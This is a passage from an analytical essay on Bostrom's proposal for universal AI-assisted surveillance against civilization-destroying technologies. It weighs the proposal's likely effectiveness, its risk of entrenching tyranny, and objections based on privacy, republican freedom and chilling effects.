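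This is good evidence that collecting data on everyone does not automatically reveal hidden attackers. It is weaker evidence about the High-tech Panopticon, which would use cameras and microphones to collect far more than a list of telephone calls. The NSA's analysts also had to start each search from a number they already had reason to associate with terrorism. The programme was therefore badly suited to finding a loner with no suspicious contacts, the kind of attacker Bostrom's argument is most concerned with. Even an excellent system would also have found few plots if there were few in the United States during those years.

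The twelve cases came from a list of 54 that the agencies compiled. The other 42 involved a different programme, under Section 702 of a foreign intelligence law, which let the government collect the emails and telephone calls of particular foreigners abroad. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed that programme separately. The agencies chose the cases, and a count does not show how important each one was. Still, by the agencies' account, reading the messages of selected targets contributed to more successes than storing everybody's call records.

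### Patterns and leads

Jonas and Harper distinguish two ways of searching data for terrorists. In subject-based analysis, investigators start with a known suspect and trace his connections. In pattern-based analysis, which they call predictive data mining, a computer searches everyone's records for signs of an attack. They think subject-based analysis works and predictive data mining wastes investigators' time.

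Their main example is the September 11 plot. In January 2000, surveillance of a meeting in Kuala Lumpur identified Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar as suspected terrorists. The CIA learned in March that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not tell the FBI. When the FBI began looking for the two men in August 2001, it gave the job to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Al-Hazmi had been listed in the San Diego telephone directory under his own name. Both men took part in the hijackings, and several other hijackers shared addresses, telephone numbers or credit cards with one another. The official commission on the attacks concluded that detaining the pair might have derailed the plot.

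This case shows that the authorities can fail even when they have the information they need, and that following leads would have been a good way to find this group. The case is less relevant to Type-1 vulnerabilities, because someone who works alone with household materials may leave no connections to trace, whereas nineteen conspirators leave many. Only a search for patterns could find dangerous people who have no links to known suspects.

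Pattern searches need past examples, however. Companies detect credit card fraud with models built from thousands of known frauds a year. Jonas and Harper point out that major terrorist attacks were too rare, and too different from one another, to provide a similar pattern. A government could instead investigate anyone whose behaviour is unusual, but everyone is unusual in some way. If software checked 1,000 independent habits and flagged anyone in the most unusual 0.1 per cent for any of them, it would flag about 63 per cent of the population.

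They also describe an experiment by Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint. Soon after September 11, Asher searched his records for people in America who seemed likely to have terrorist ties, using ethnicity and religion among his criteria. His list of the 1,200 people he considered most threatening included five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that over 99 per cent of the names were false positives, even though Asher already knew who the hijackers were and how they had operated.

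The hijackers this list missed are a worse problem than its false positives. Five of the 1,200 people on it were hijackers, or one in 240, whereas the 19 hijackers were about one in 16 million of the American population. A list this concentrated would be extremely useful before an attack, because the police can investigate 1,200 people. But Asher had the benefit of hindsight, and his list still left out 14 of the 19. That would be a complete failure against a weapon that a single person could use to kill billions.

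### What has AI changed?

AI makes it possible to watch everyone at a price governments might pay. If one human watcher could follow ten people at a time, monitoring the whole world would take 820 million watchers on duty at once. With AI doing the first check, the examples above would take between 26,000 and 2.6 million officers a day.

Even if all of Bostrom's $140 per person per year were spent on AI analysis, a system that examined one image of each person per second would have to process about 225,000 images per dollar. Engineers could save money by having a cheap program discard 99 per cent of the footage and send the rest to a more capable one. The capable program could then cost 100 times as much per image, but it would never receive anything that the cheap one had wrongly discarded.

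AI has also weakened the objection that there are too few past attacks to learn from. In 2006 a detection program generally needed many examples of what it was meant to detect. Current AI models can compare a recording with a written description, so if the recipe for a new weapon became public, engineers could give the model the recipe. American agencies also have far more data to train on than they once did. *Data, AI, and the Future of U.S. Counterterrorism*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes petabytes of relevant data gathered over 20 years and a push since 2018 to apply AI across national security work. But this data concerns past terrorism, and it may not help much in detecting someone who uses a technology that nobody has used before.

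Better AI could reduce the number of people under close surveillance. Chatham House (2019), a foreign policy institute in London, suggested that accurate predictions would let the authorities concentrate on the people most likely to pose a threat and intrude less on everyone else. This is plausible for the later stages, such as an officer listening to a conversation, but in Bostrom's system the software must first examine everybody to decide whom the officers can ignore.

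If the AI judged every waking minute separately, it could make only about one false alarm per ten million minutes of video if it were to wrongly flag no more than 0.01 per cent of people a day. Engineers could measure this rate directly by running the system on the public and counting the false alarms.

The share of attackers the system misses is much harder to measure, because there are hardly any real attackers to test it on. Testers could stage attempts instead. If the system caught all *n* of them, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that its true miss rate was below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of 99 per cent detection would take 300 tests without a miss. Showing that the chance of missing even one of 8,200 attackers was below 1 per cent would take about 2.4 million. The staged attempts would also have to resemble what real attackers would do, which nobody can know for an undiscovered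 weapon. High scores on tasks such as recognizing faces or transcribing speech show that AI can read the recordings, but not how often it would recognize a plot.

An attacker would also try to look harmless. Chatham House lists this among the known risks of AI, along with bias and the limits of the data an algorithm can use. A detection rate measured on people who don't know or care about the system may therefore overstate the share of attackers it would catch.

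### Failures that better sensors would not cure

Some people have innocent reasons to do nearly everything an attack requires. A scientist who studies dangerous viruses orders the same materials and performs many of the same procedures whether she wants to cure a disease or spread one. Even a perfect recording of her work might not reveal her purpose until she removed something from the laboratory. The system could flag all such scientists permanently, but that would not help identify which of them planned an attack.

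The people who run the system are another weakness. If it needs 410,000 officers every day and each works five days a week, its total staff is about 574,000. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there is a 44 per cent chance that the staff includes at least one. Careful vetting could lower this, but an official with no wish for mass death might still let an attack through because of a bribe or a threat, or to protect a relative. Bostrom's design has other people and programs watching the officers, which would make betrayal harder but would also give more people access to the system.

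A country that refused to take part would also leave a gap. If it had 1 per cent of the world's population, it would contain about 82 of the 8,200 would-be attackers, as many as a worldwide system would miss if it stopped 99 per cent of them. The number could be higher if attackers moved there from elsewhere.

A state could also join a worldwide surveillance network but exempt some of its own people. Governments that keep military research secret would be reluctant to let it record their weapons laboratories, which employ some of the people most able to build a new weapon.

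## Would such a system bring about tyranny, and would that be worse?

A surveillance system that could stop nearly every attacker could also stop nearly every dissident, because police who can see a man building a bomb in his kitchen can also see him printing leaflets or planning a strike. Bostrom acknowledges that such tools could help despotic governments protect themselves from rebellion. He also warns that if a world government fell under the control of a pernicious ideology or a special interest group, political progress might end permanently, because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

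This objection applies even to people who don't value privacy, because anyone who wants to prevent global catastrophes has to ask whether the system would cause one.

### Why a tyranny might last

Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of life and allow no opposition. Several of the best-known ones collapsed within a few decades. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered how a future one might last much longer. The chapter appeared in a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković.

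In a preview of the chapter on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that a regime's survival depends mainly on succession. A dictator eventually dies, and his successor may not share his convictions. If the regime lets its future leaders learn from the outside world, they may lose faith in the system. It could shut them off from foreign ideas, but it would fall dangerously far behind its freer rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without this risk. Caplan concluded that the main political danger is movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem.

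Bostrom's general protection against Type-1 technologies would combine strong global governance with universal surveillance. The governance could remove outside competition, and the surveillance would let a ruler examine everything a possible successor had ever said to his friends. Caplan's argument is therefore more worrying for a worldwide Panopticon than for one in a single country. But the argument has never been tested, since every totalitarian state so far has had rivals.

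Caplan estimated a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He repeated the figure in a 2008 Econlib post, acknowledging that it involved guesswork. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, the probability is about 0.5 per cent a century.

Caplan's 5 per cent estimate does not show how much a surveillance system would add to the risk of lasting tyranny, because it averages over futures with and without one. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the world builds such a system, and that the chance of lasting tyranny is 17 per cent with it and 2 per cent without it. The overall probability is then 5 per cent, but building the system adds 15 percentage points. If the chances were instead 6 per cent with the system and 4.75 per cent without it, the overall probability would still be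 5 per cent, but the system would add only 1.25 points.

Caplan also drew the general lesson from the history of totalitarianism that people underrate moderation and inaction. He wrote that many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century gradually grew rich, while many that waged "total war" on it choked off growth and starved. He feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday might become the excuse for a world government that turned totalitarian. But nuclear war was the only other danger in the book that he found frightening. Someone who considers engineered pandemics a serious threat could accept his 5 per cent estimate and still disagree with him about what to do.

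The careers charity 80,000 Hours is less worried. Its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* accepts that monitoring regimes meant to stop the misuse of technology could centralize power, which totalitarians might then capture. But it does not consider this particularly likely, because a regime trying to entrench itself would face serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. A working Panopticon would weaken those obstacles. Its builders would already have solved many of the technical problems, the police could see resistance forming, and a truly global system would leave no outside countries to oppose it.

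### What would the rulers do?

Maxwell Tabarrok's 2022 post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes a stronger claim than Caplan's. Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall, which would count against it even if nothing else mattered. He points out that states were responsible for the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people, the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's, and the governments of China and the Soviet Union probably killed more than 100 million people between them.

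The last figure is about 4 per cent of the world's population in 1950, well short of Bostrom's 15 per cent, and the killing took decades. But none of these governments ruled the whole world. A world government that killed as large a share of its subjects as the Khmer Rouge did would cross the threshold. The Mongol conquests are a weaker example because they were wars of expansion, which a world government could not fight.

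Tabarrok argues that a government must stay in power to do anything else, so even rulers who sincerely wanted to prevent catastrophes would have a reason to hunt down dissenters. He expects at least 15 per cent of the population to resent and resist the state. He thinks the state would also look for scapegoats and suppress harmless inventions, because a static society is easier to control than a growing one. It might search for black balls itself, since destructive weapons would help it deter revolts.

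A commenter replied that a state with immensely powerful AI would have no need to execute dissenters, because they could not threaten it. Bostrom makes a similar point in a footnote, but he also notes that rulers would have less to lose by killing their subjects. Today a leader who murders a large part of his own population usually harms himself, because he provokes revolts and wrecks the economy. An AI police force could suppress the revolts, and robots could replace the workers.

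Tabarrok also argues that governments often fail to solve problems they have the power to solve. He writes that most states spend billions subsidizing cars and fossil fuels despite the obvious harm. He accuses Bostrom of overlooking this, and quotes Bostrom's remark that with effective global governance the solution to "safe first strike" becomes "trivial". A commenter answered that a solution can be trivial without anyone adopting it. The commenter is right about Bostrom, who lists political drift away from the public interest among the dangers of world government. But Tabarrok is right that a government with the power to prevent a catastrophe may not use it.

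Tabarrok also overstated Bostrom's position when he wrote that, on Bostrom's view, even a small credence in the hypothesis would require controlling and watching everyone on earth. When a commenter objected, he admitted that he "got a little sloppy". The danger of tyranny could outweigh Bostrom's *pro tanto* case without refuting it. To show that it does outweigh it, Tabarrok would need to compare the risk the system adds with the risk it removes, and he estimates neither.

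One commenter also suggested a milder policy, in which the authorities would watch particular activities unusually closely until the danger had passed. Tabarrok replied that this works only if there is a reliable way to take the powers back. Democracies have sometimes done this. The United States, for example, ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, two years after Snowden revealed it. But that took a leak, a free press and an elected legislature, none of which a worldwide tyranny would have.

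### Surveillance systems already in use

*From Democracies to Autocracies*, by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, traces six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia from their conception to their current use. The researchers examined most of their sources in July and August 2025.

The Russian case is the closest to what critics of a standby Panopticon fear. The Moscow metro introduced a facial recognition system called Sfera to make paying fares easier. By 2022, the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for protesting. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them before major holidays, when no new protest had begun. Russia's biometric data law does not restrict the police or the intelligence services.

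In Xinjiang, in western China, a policing system combines biometric, medical, location and other records on the Uyghur minority. Officials can also record that someone gave money to a mosque. The system's cameras use advanced image recognition, but simple rules determine whom it marks for detention. Such a crude system would be almost useless against a Type-1 weapon, because it would miss too many real attackers. It can still terrify a population, and jailing the wrong people may make it more frightening.

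Repression is also easier than prevention because a revolt needs many people. If the police have an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing each person involved in a plot, a lone attacker escapes notice 90 per cent of the time, but a conspiracy of 100 people does so only about 0.003 per cent of the time. A Panopticon could therefore miss too many lone attackers to save civilization but still catch enough conspiracies to keep a dictator in power.

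The researchers found weak controls in democracies as well. The American company Flock Safety has licence plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Police must record a reason for each search of the data, but investigators found that the reasons were often too vague for a useful audit. Informal sharing has also let federal agencies get around state laws. In Britain, police officers have wide discretion over how they use facial recognition vans.

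Amsterdam is a more encouraging case. The city built SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud, but tests showed it was more likely to wrongly flag applications from non-citizens. Officials scrapped it after a series of audits. It is the only one of the six systems the researchers describe as formally dismantled, although the Israeli military may have stopped using its system.

Sania and her colleagues conclude that a country's type of government does not fully explain which systems have dangerous features. But they chose six cases and looked for features that enable repression, leaving those that restrain it for later research, so their evidence cannot show how often surveillance turns a democracy into an autocracy. Russia and China, the two worst cases of political repression, were authoritarian before they built these systems. They are therefore better evidence that surveillance strengthens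 a repressive government than that it makes a free one repressive.

### Could repression create more attackers?

The case for surveillance treats the number of people who would destroy civilization as fixed. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković argues that it depends partly on how governments behave. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death. The authorities then brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade. Years later, at a secret military radio base, she receives a message from an alien civilization that warns humanity not to reply. By then she despises humankind, so she replies and invites the aliens to invade.

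Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He fears a vicious circle in which governments expand surveillance to protect civilization, the creeping totalitarianism embitters more people, and the larger residual seems to justify still more surveillance.

How much it matters if repression enlarges the residual depends on the weapon. Suppose all 8,200 members of the residual can use one that destroys a single city, and the system stops 99 per cent of them. Repression would have to increase the residual a hundredfold, to 820,000 people, before as many attacks succeeded as with no surveillance. If the system stopped only half of them, doubling the residual would be enough. If a single success can devastate civilization, smaller increases matter even with a very good system. When the system stops 99.99 per cent of attackers, doubling the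 residual raises the chance of at least one success from 56 to 81 per cent.

Ye is dangerous because she is a scientist with access to a powerful transmitter. In the earlier example, 1 in 1,000 of the residual had the means to attack, so only about eight people in the world had both the motive and the ability. Eight more embittered specialists would double that number. A repressive state that persecuted its scientists, or forced them to work in its laboratories, might create such specialists.

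Ćirković supports the idea with a novel and with scholarship on totalitarian ideology, but he gives no data on how many people repression has radicalized in this way. Radicalization clearly has other causes too. In the same novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of his ecological beliefs, and in the real world Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan. As an addition to Bostrom's framework, Ćirković proposes that governments limit totalitarian movements and deradicalize people. He accepts that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon might still be necessary.

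### Dividing control of the system

One of Bostrom's three replies to the fear of tyranny is a design principle called structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information she legitimately needed.

Some of the technology for surveillance that protects privacy exists. Suppose the police think that one gang committed several robberies and want to know which phones were near every robbery. Ordinarily they would need a list of all the phones near each one, which would expose thousands of innocent people. Cryptographers have developed a method that compares encrypted lists and reveals only the phone numbers that appear on every list.

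Dividing permission among several parties reduces the risk of abuse, but it can also delay a response to a real emergency. Suppose five institutions each hold a digital key, and each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an abuse and a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable in a crisis. If the system needs all five keys, the chance of abuse is 0.001 per cent, but the system will not start in 23 per cent of crises. If any three keys are enough, the chance of abuse rises to about 0.9 per cent, and the chance that the system will not start falls to about 0.1 per cent.

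These figures assume that the institutions decide independently. A party that wins control of the courts, the police and the legislature may gain every key at once. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, adding more keyholders within the same government cannot reduce the risk below that. Keyholders in rival countries would be harder to capture together, but would also be more likely to disagree in an emergency. A strong enough world government could eventually control them all.

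People can also give permission without exercising any judgement. The Israeli military says that analysts check the targets its Lavender system identifies in Gaza. According to investigative reports cited in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each, just long enough to check that the target was male. Encryption would not have prevented this, since the analysts were authorized to see the information.

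Bostrom claims only that there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that is effective and "somewhat resistant" to abuse, and he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. He adds that officials could subvert a well-intentioned project while building it, that flaws might appear only after years of normal use, and that even a successful system could inspire imitations that lack its safeguards. Structured transparency is a good reason to think some surveillance systems would be much safer than others, but it protects people better from a dishonest official than from a government that can rewrite the rules and replace the equipment.

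### Building it before a panic

Bostrom also replies that a careful project might reduce the overall risk of tyranny. If nobody builds a safe system in calm times, a frightened government may hastily build a dangerous one after an attack. The careful project would add some risk, but it would remove the risk from the hasty one.

Let *a* be the chance that the careful project leads to lasting tyranny, *c* the chance that, without it, a crisis produces a hasty project, and *b* the chance that the hasty project leads to lasting tyranny. If the careful project always prevents the hasty one, it changes the risk of lasting tyranny by *a* − *cb*. With *c* at 20 per cent and *b* at 30 per cent, the hasty project contributes 6 percentage points of risk. A careful project with a 4 per cent risk would then make lasting tyranny 2 points less likely, while one with an 8 per cent risk would make it 2 points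 more likely.

A panic can happen without a black ball, which helps Bostrom's case. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were enough to prompt the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. A hasty project may therefore be much more likely than a Type-1 vulnerability.

But a careful project might not prevent a hasty one. In a panic, a government could strip the safeguards from an existing system within days, whereas building one from scratch would take years. The speed that makes a standby system useful against an attacker would also make it useful in a coup. The project would also have to stay careful for a long time, which in the earlier example was about 90 years on average before anyone needed the system. If a would-be tyrant had only a 0.1 per cent chance of capturing it each year, the chance of capture over 90 years would be nearly 9 per cent. The reply is therefore most convincing when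 a hasty project is likely soon and a careful one would be hard to convert.

### How much added risk is worth accepting?

Bostrom's remaining reply is that even if the system did make tyranny more likely, the protection might be worth it. The comparison needs five quantities:

- *p* is the probability that a vulnerability appears which the system could address.
- *s* is the share of the expected harm that the system would avert, beyond what narrower measures would avert anyway.
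- *D* is the harm of devastation.
- *q* is the probability of lasting tyranny that the system adds.
- *T* is the harm of that tyranny.

Leaving aside the system's other costs and benefits, it reduces expected harm if

*p* × *s* × *D* > *q* × *T*.

The probabilities of a vulnerability and of tyranny must cover the same period. It would be a mistake to compare the chance of a vulnerability over a thousand years with the chance of tyranny over the next fifty.

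Suppose *p* is 1 per cent, the system averts 80 per cent of the harm, and it adds 2 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. The left side is then 0.008*D* and the right side is 0.02*T*, so the system does more harm than good if lasting tyranny is more than 40 per cent as bad as devastation.

The table gives this break-even ratio for other probabilities, with *s* still at 80 per cent. The system is not worth having if the harm of tyranny, divided by the harm of devastation, exceeds the figure shown.

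| Probability of a vulnerability | Tyranny risk rises by 0.5 points | By 2 points | By 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 16 | 4 | 0.8 |

The results range from a strong case for the system to an overwhelming case against it, and nobody can rule out most of these combinations. Someone who considers a Type-1 vulnerability very unlikely should reject the system even if it adds only a small risk of tyranny. Someone who thinks the chance of such a vulnerability is one in ten might accept an increase of 2 percentage points in the risk of tyranny, unless tyranny would be more than four times as bad as devastation.

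The share of harm the system averts also depends on who runs it. The book review *Global catastrophic risks* (2008) highlights a claim from the book's chapter on totalitarianism that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters, but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. If so, a tyranny might be good at stopping weapons it knew about but bad at noticing new ones. That would be a serious weakness in a system meant to protect people from unforeseen inventions.

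### Comparing the two harms

How bad tyranny would be compared with devastation depends heavily on how long the tyranny lasts. At Bostrom's threshold, devastation kills about 1.23 billion people. If each would otherwise have lived another 40 years, about 49 billion years of life are lost. Suppose a world tyranny makes each year of life a tenth less valuable for 8.2 billion people. That is equivalent to losing 0.82 billion years of life every year, so after 60 years the tyranny has done as much harm as the devastation.

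In the worked case, where the break-even ratio is 40 per cent, a tyranny lasting 24 years would cancel the benefit. One that lasted a thousand years, as Caplan imagined, would be about 17 times as bad as the devastation. If tyranny took away only a hundredth of the value of each year, it would have to last 240 years to cancel the benefit. These figures leave out anyone the regime kills, and the suffering and economic losses of people who survive the devastation. Many people would also deny that years of life can measure the harm of oppression.

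The comparison changes if the vulnerability threatens human extinction, because the loss then includes every future generation. A tyranny that lasted for the rest of human history and took away a tenth of the value of every life would be a tenth as bad as extinction. In the worked case, the system would pass the test because a tenth is less than 40 per cent, but it would fail if the tyranny took away half the value of every life. A tyranny that made most lives not worth living would be worse than extinction, and even a small added chance of it could outweigh the protection.

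## Can watching everyone be justified to those who are watched?

A worldwide surveillance system would intrude on billions of harmless people even if no tyrant ever captured it and no official ever misused a recording. Anyone who wants to build it therefore owes those people a reason to accept it. One philosopher has tried to find such a reason, although his principles would normally lead him to oppose the system.

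### A libertarian's question

In *The Case for Tyranny*, the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) describes an argument against liberty that he finds hard to answer. The argument is for what he calls "a pretty intrusive state". He chose the title to attract readers, and he isn't defending censorship or concentration camps.

He begins with the number of people who might live in the future. If the population stays at 8 billion for another million years and people live 80 years on average, there will be 8 billion × 1,000,000 / 80, or 100 trillion, future lives. A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction this century therefore has an expected loss of 100 million lives, though most people would laugh at anyone who worried about it.

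Huemer then explains why freedom has been safe so far. He thinks free societies have more crime than police states, but that this crime does far less harm than the poverty and oppression of the Soviet bloc did. Even the worst terrorists killed only a few thousand people, and anyone who wanted to kill more needed a government. He expects this to change because technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and because nearly anything that can do great good can also do great harm. Airliner fuel, for example, can carry passengers across an ocean or bring down a skyscraper. If these trends continue long enough, he argues, a single person will be able to destroy everything, and at least one of 8 billion people will want to.

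Huemer considers three responses. Governments could restrict the most dangerous technologies, but they may not foresee all of them. Engineers could build defences, but destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. Or everyone, especially government officials, could live under constant observation, so that others could step in as soon as someone started trying to destroy the world. Huemer doesn't recommend the third response. He lists "a better alternative" as a fourth, but leaves it blank and asks readers to fill it in.

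Libertarians can accept Huemer's argument up to this point without giving up their principles, because most of them agree that the police may stop a murderer. But they also want the police to have some reason to suspect a particular person before searching his home. Huemer's argument gives a reason to worry about people in general, which isn't grounds for suspecting any particular person.

His prediction is also bolder than Bostrom's, who leaves open whether such a technology will ever exist. Tools can keep improving without ever letting one person kill everyone, and Sandberg compared weapons and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. One reader suggested that civilization might grow as fast as the damage one person can do, especially if people settle other planets. Huemer replied that people seem much closer to world-destroying technology than to permanent settlements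 elsewhere.

Another reader, drawing on public choice economics, which studies the incentives of politicians and officials, argued that the state has been the best tool in history for small groups who wanted to ruin whole peoples, and that nobody should assume it would prevent extinction better than a free market. Huemer agreed that states are dangerous, but answered that this does nothing about "crazy individuals". A third reader, whose parents had travelled in the Soviet bloc, confirmed that violent crime there was rare but described a huge amount of bribery and theft from the state, which is a bad sign for a surveillance system that depends on honest officials.

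### A right to privacy

Many philosophers think that rights limit what a government may do to some people for the benefit of others. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five dying ones with her organs. Someone who thinks privacy is such a right will not accept a camera in her bedroom merely because the benefits to everyone else add up to more than her loss.

But few people think the right to privacy is as strong as the right to life, and most accept that it has exceptions. For example, a judge can let the police search a house or tap a telephone. Unlike the surgeon's patient, the person under surveillance also benefits, because the system protects her too.

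The protection she gets depends on how likely the danger is. In the example from the discussion of tyranny, the chance of a vulnerability was 1 per cent and the system averted 80 per cent of the harm. If devastation kills 15 per cent of the world's people, the system saves nearly 10 million lives on average, but it reduces each person's chance of dying by only 0.12 percentage points, or about 1 in 830. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is roughly 1 in 100, and many Americans would probably refuse to wear a camera for life even to eliminate that risk.

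If the vulnerability were certain, the same system would reduce each person's chance of dying by 12 percentage points, and refusing it would be much harder to defend. The right to privacy is therefore a powerful objection to constant recording as a precaution, but it weakens once somebody has published instructions for a weapon that can kill billions. This is a problem for Bostrom's argument that the system may have to exist before anyone knows of the danger.

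One of Huemer's readers argued that people don't need privacy, because hunter-gatherers lived without secrets for hundreds of thousands of years. But the members of a small band could all watch one another. In the High-tech Panopticon, officers can see into people's homes, but those people can't watch the officers. The comparison would be fairer if they could.

### Power that nobody uses

According to a republican tradition in political philosophy, which Philip Pettit did much to revive, a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power over her. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because even if the master never gives an order, he could start tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it.

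Bostrom quotes a warning from Julian Sanchez about compulsory cameras in people's homes. In Sanchez's example, the police turn the cameras on only with a warrant, and they obey the law for many years. Sanchez fears that the cameras would be hard to remove and that worse people might one day control them. On the republican view, the householders lose some freedom as soon as the cameras are installed, even if no one ever misuses them, because their privacy now depends on the restraint of whoever controls the cameras.

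This makes Bostrom's standby system less of a compromise than it first appears. Leaving most of the cameras off would make the system much less intrusive, but the authorities would have almost as much power over people as if the cameras were on.

A defender of the system can reply that attackers have unchecked power too. In the easy nukes world, thousands of strangers could each destroy a person's city whenever they liked, so she would depend on their restraint as well. Someone who cares about this kind of freedom therefore has a reason to want a police force that can stop such attackers.

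Bostrom's safeguards would reduce the arbitrary power of the police by letting independent institutions or panels of randomly chosen citizens check them. But the people under surveillance would also need a way to challenge decisions and to shut the system down. A single superpower that imposed the system on everyone else would give most people no way to do either.

In *The Freedom of Future People*, the philosopher Andreas Schmidt argues that protecting the freedom of later generations can justify restrictions now, as seems plausible for climate policy. He expects limited conflict between present and future freedom, because arrangements that are good for freedom in the long run usually preserve it in the short run too. His argument fits surveillance less well than climate policy, because cutting emissions now reduces the burden on later generations, whereas they would have to wear the surveillance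 tags themselves for as long as the vulnerability lasted.

### A hundred innocent people for every plotter

Bostrom expects that after several attacks the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, though he does not recommend it. The policy is a good test of how far states should relax the presumption of innocence.

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this means that a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent, whereas the policy in Bostrom's example jails people at a probability of 1 per cent.

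Frightened people would understandably support jailing people on slight suspicion. If a plotter would otherwise kill a million people, jailing someone with a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter saves 10,000 lives on average, compared with a hundredth of a life for jailing someone with a 1 per cent chance of committing a single murder.

A government could also argue that preventive detention is not punishment, since health authorities can quarantine people who may carry a dangerous disease without accusing them of a crime. But quarantine usually ends within days or weeks, once a test or the passage of time shows that the person is safe. No test can show that someone will never want to destroy a city, so their detention might never end. If quarantine is the precedent, the state should at least give detainees comfortable conditions, compensation and regular reviews of their cases.

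Universal surveillance is easier to justify to the people subjected to it than mass detention is. Police who can watch everyone have less need to jail people on weak evidence, because they can wait until someone starts building a weapon. Recordings can also clear innocent suspects. In the earlier example, the monitoring software also flagged about 100 innocent people for each attacker, but most of them would have to answer an officer's questions, which is much better than going to prison.

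But the presumption of innocence also protects people from having to explain themselves without good reason. In the Panopticon, the search begins before there is any suspicion and never stops. Even taking off the tag to be alone could get someone into trouble. A defender might compare this to airport security, which also searches everybody without accusing them. That comparison has some force, but a traveller can choose not to fly, and the search is over in a few minutes.

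### The loss of dissent and experiment

Bostrom accepts that people who think everything they do is on the record may become "blandly conventional", and that people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives could no longer rely on anonymity. There is some evidence that much weaker surveillance already affects what people read.

In *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when the press began to report Snowden's revelations about online surveillance. According to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*, he examined monthly views of articles on 48 topics that a US government department had identified. He found an immediate and statistically significant decline. Citizen Lab's summary of the study, *Chilling Effects* (2016), reports a fall of nearly 30 per cent, and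 a larger one for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive.

A fall in traffic can have other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for example, may have briefly increased public interest in terrorism, which would then have declined anyway. But this would not readily explain why the more sensitive topics lost more readers. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had reported similar results for Google searches a year before Penney's paper appeared.

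Surveys show a similar pattern. Strategic Study India (2016) reports that in a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 87 per cent of American adults knew about the Snowden revelations, and about a third of those (about 29 per cent of all adults) said they had changed their internet or telephone habits as a result. 13 per cent said they avoided certain terms online, and 14 per cent said they were having more conversations in person instead of by telephone. People's accounts of their own behaviour are less reliable than counts of page views, but unlike page views, they give the reason for the change.

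None of this measures political dissent. Someone who stops reading about al-Qaeda may only have been curious, and people may return to their old habits once the news fades. But a camera that records every page a person reads is much more intrusive than anything Snowden revealed, so the effect could be larger.

Even a moderate effect can matter when an unpopular idea depends on several people acting. Suppose a reform requires one person to investigate a problem, another to write about it and a third to defend it in public. If surveillance makes each of them 30 per cent less likely to act, the chance that all three act falls by about two-thirds, because 0.7³ is about 0.34.

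Bostrom points out that surveillance could also encourage some kinds of experiment. If people had less reason to fear crime, they might trust strangers more and take part in activities they now avoid. This is plausible for a woman who would like to walk home alone at night, but less so for someone who needs to hide from neighbours who despise his religion.

Limiting the system to acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, as Bostrom suggests, would not be enough either. Large majorities have condemned blasphemy and homosexuality as well as mass murder. Attitudes toward blasphemy and homosexuality changed partly because some people broke the law for years without getting caught, and others eventually saw that they were harmless. A system that caught every offender could have prevented that change. To protect such people, the law would have to restrict the system to weapons of mass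 destruction, even if the majority wanted it to suppress other things.

### Reasons that a government cannot publish

Philosophers such as John Rawls and Thomas Nagel try to justify political authority by appealing to what reasonable people could agree to under ideal conditions, despite their differences. A post on the Uehiro Centre's blog summarizes Huemer's objections to this approach. He sees no reason to think that reasonable people would be more likely to agree on the basic principles of government than on the correct religion. He also denies that a hypothetical agreement can justify coercing real people who never agreed.

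If he is right, this standard rules out taxes and ordinary policing too, so failing it doesn't make surveillance especially hard to justify. A weaker standard requires only that citizens can examine the government's reasons and vote it out if they find them unconvincing. Most laws in a democracy can meet the weaker standard, but a measure against a secret threat may not.

The American government in the easy nukes story could not explain its ban on physics research without revealing how to make the bomb. A surveillance system would face the same difficulty every day, because its staff need to know what to look for. Telling 26,000 officers to watch for a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass would also tell them how to destroy a city. If each officer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the secret, there is about a 93 per cent chance that at least one will. Engineers could hide the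 instructions inside the software, but then neither the officers nor a court could judge whether an alarm was reasonable.

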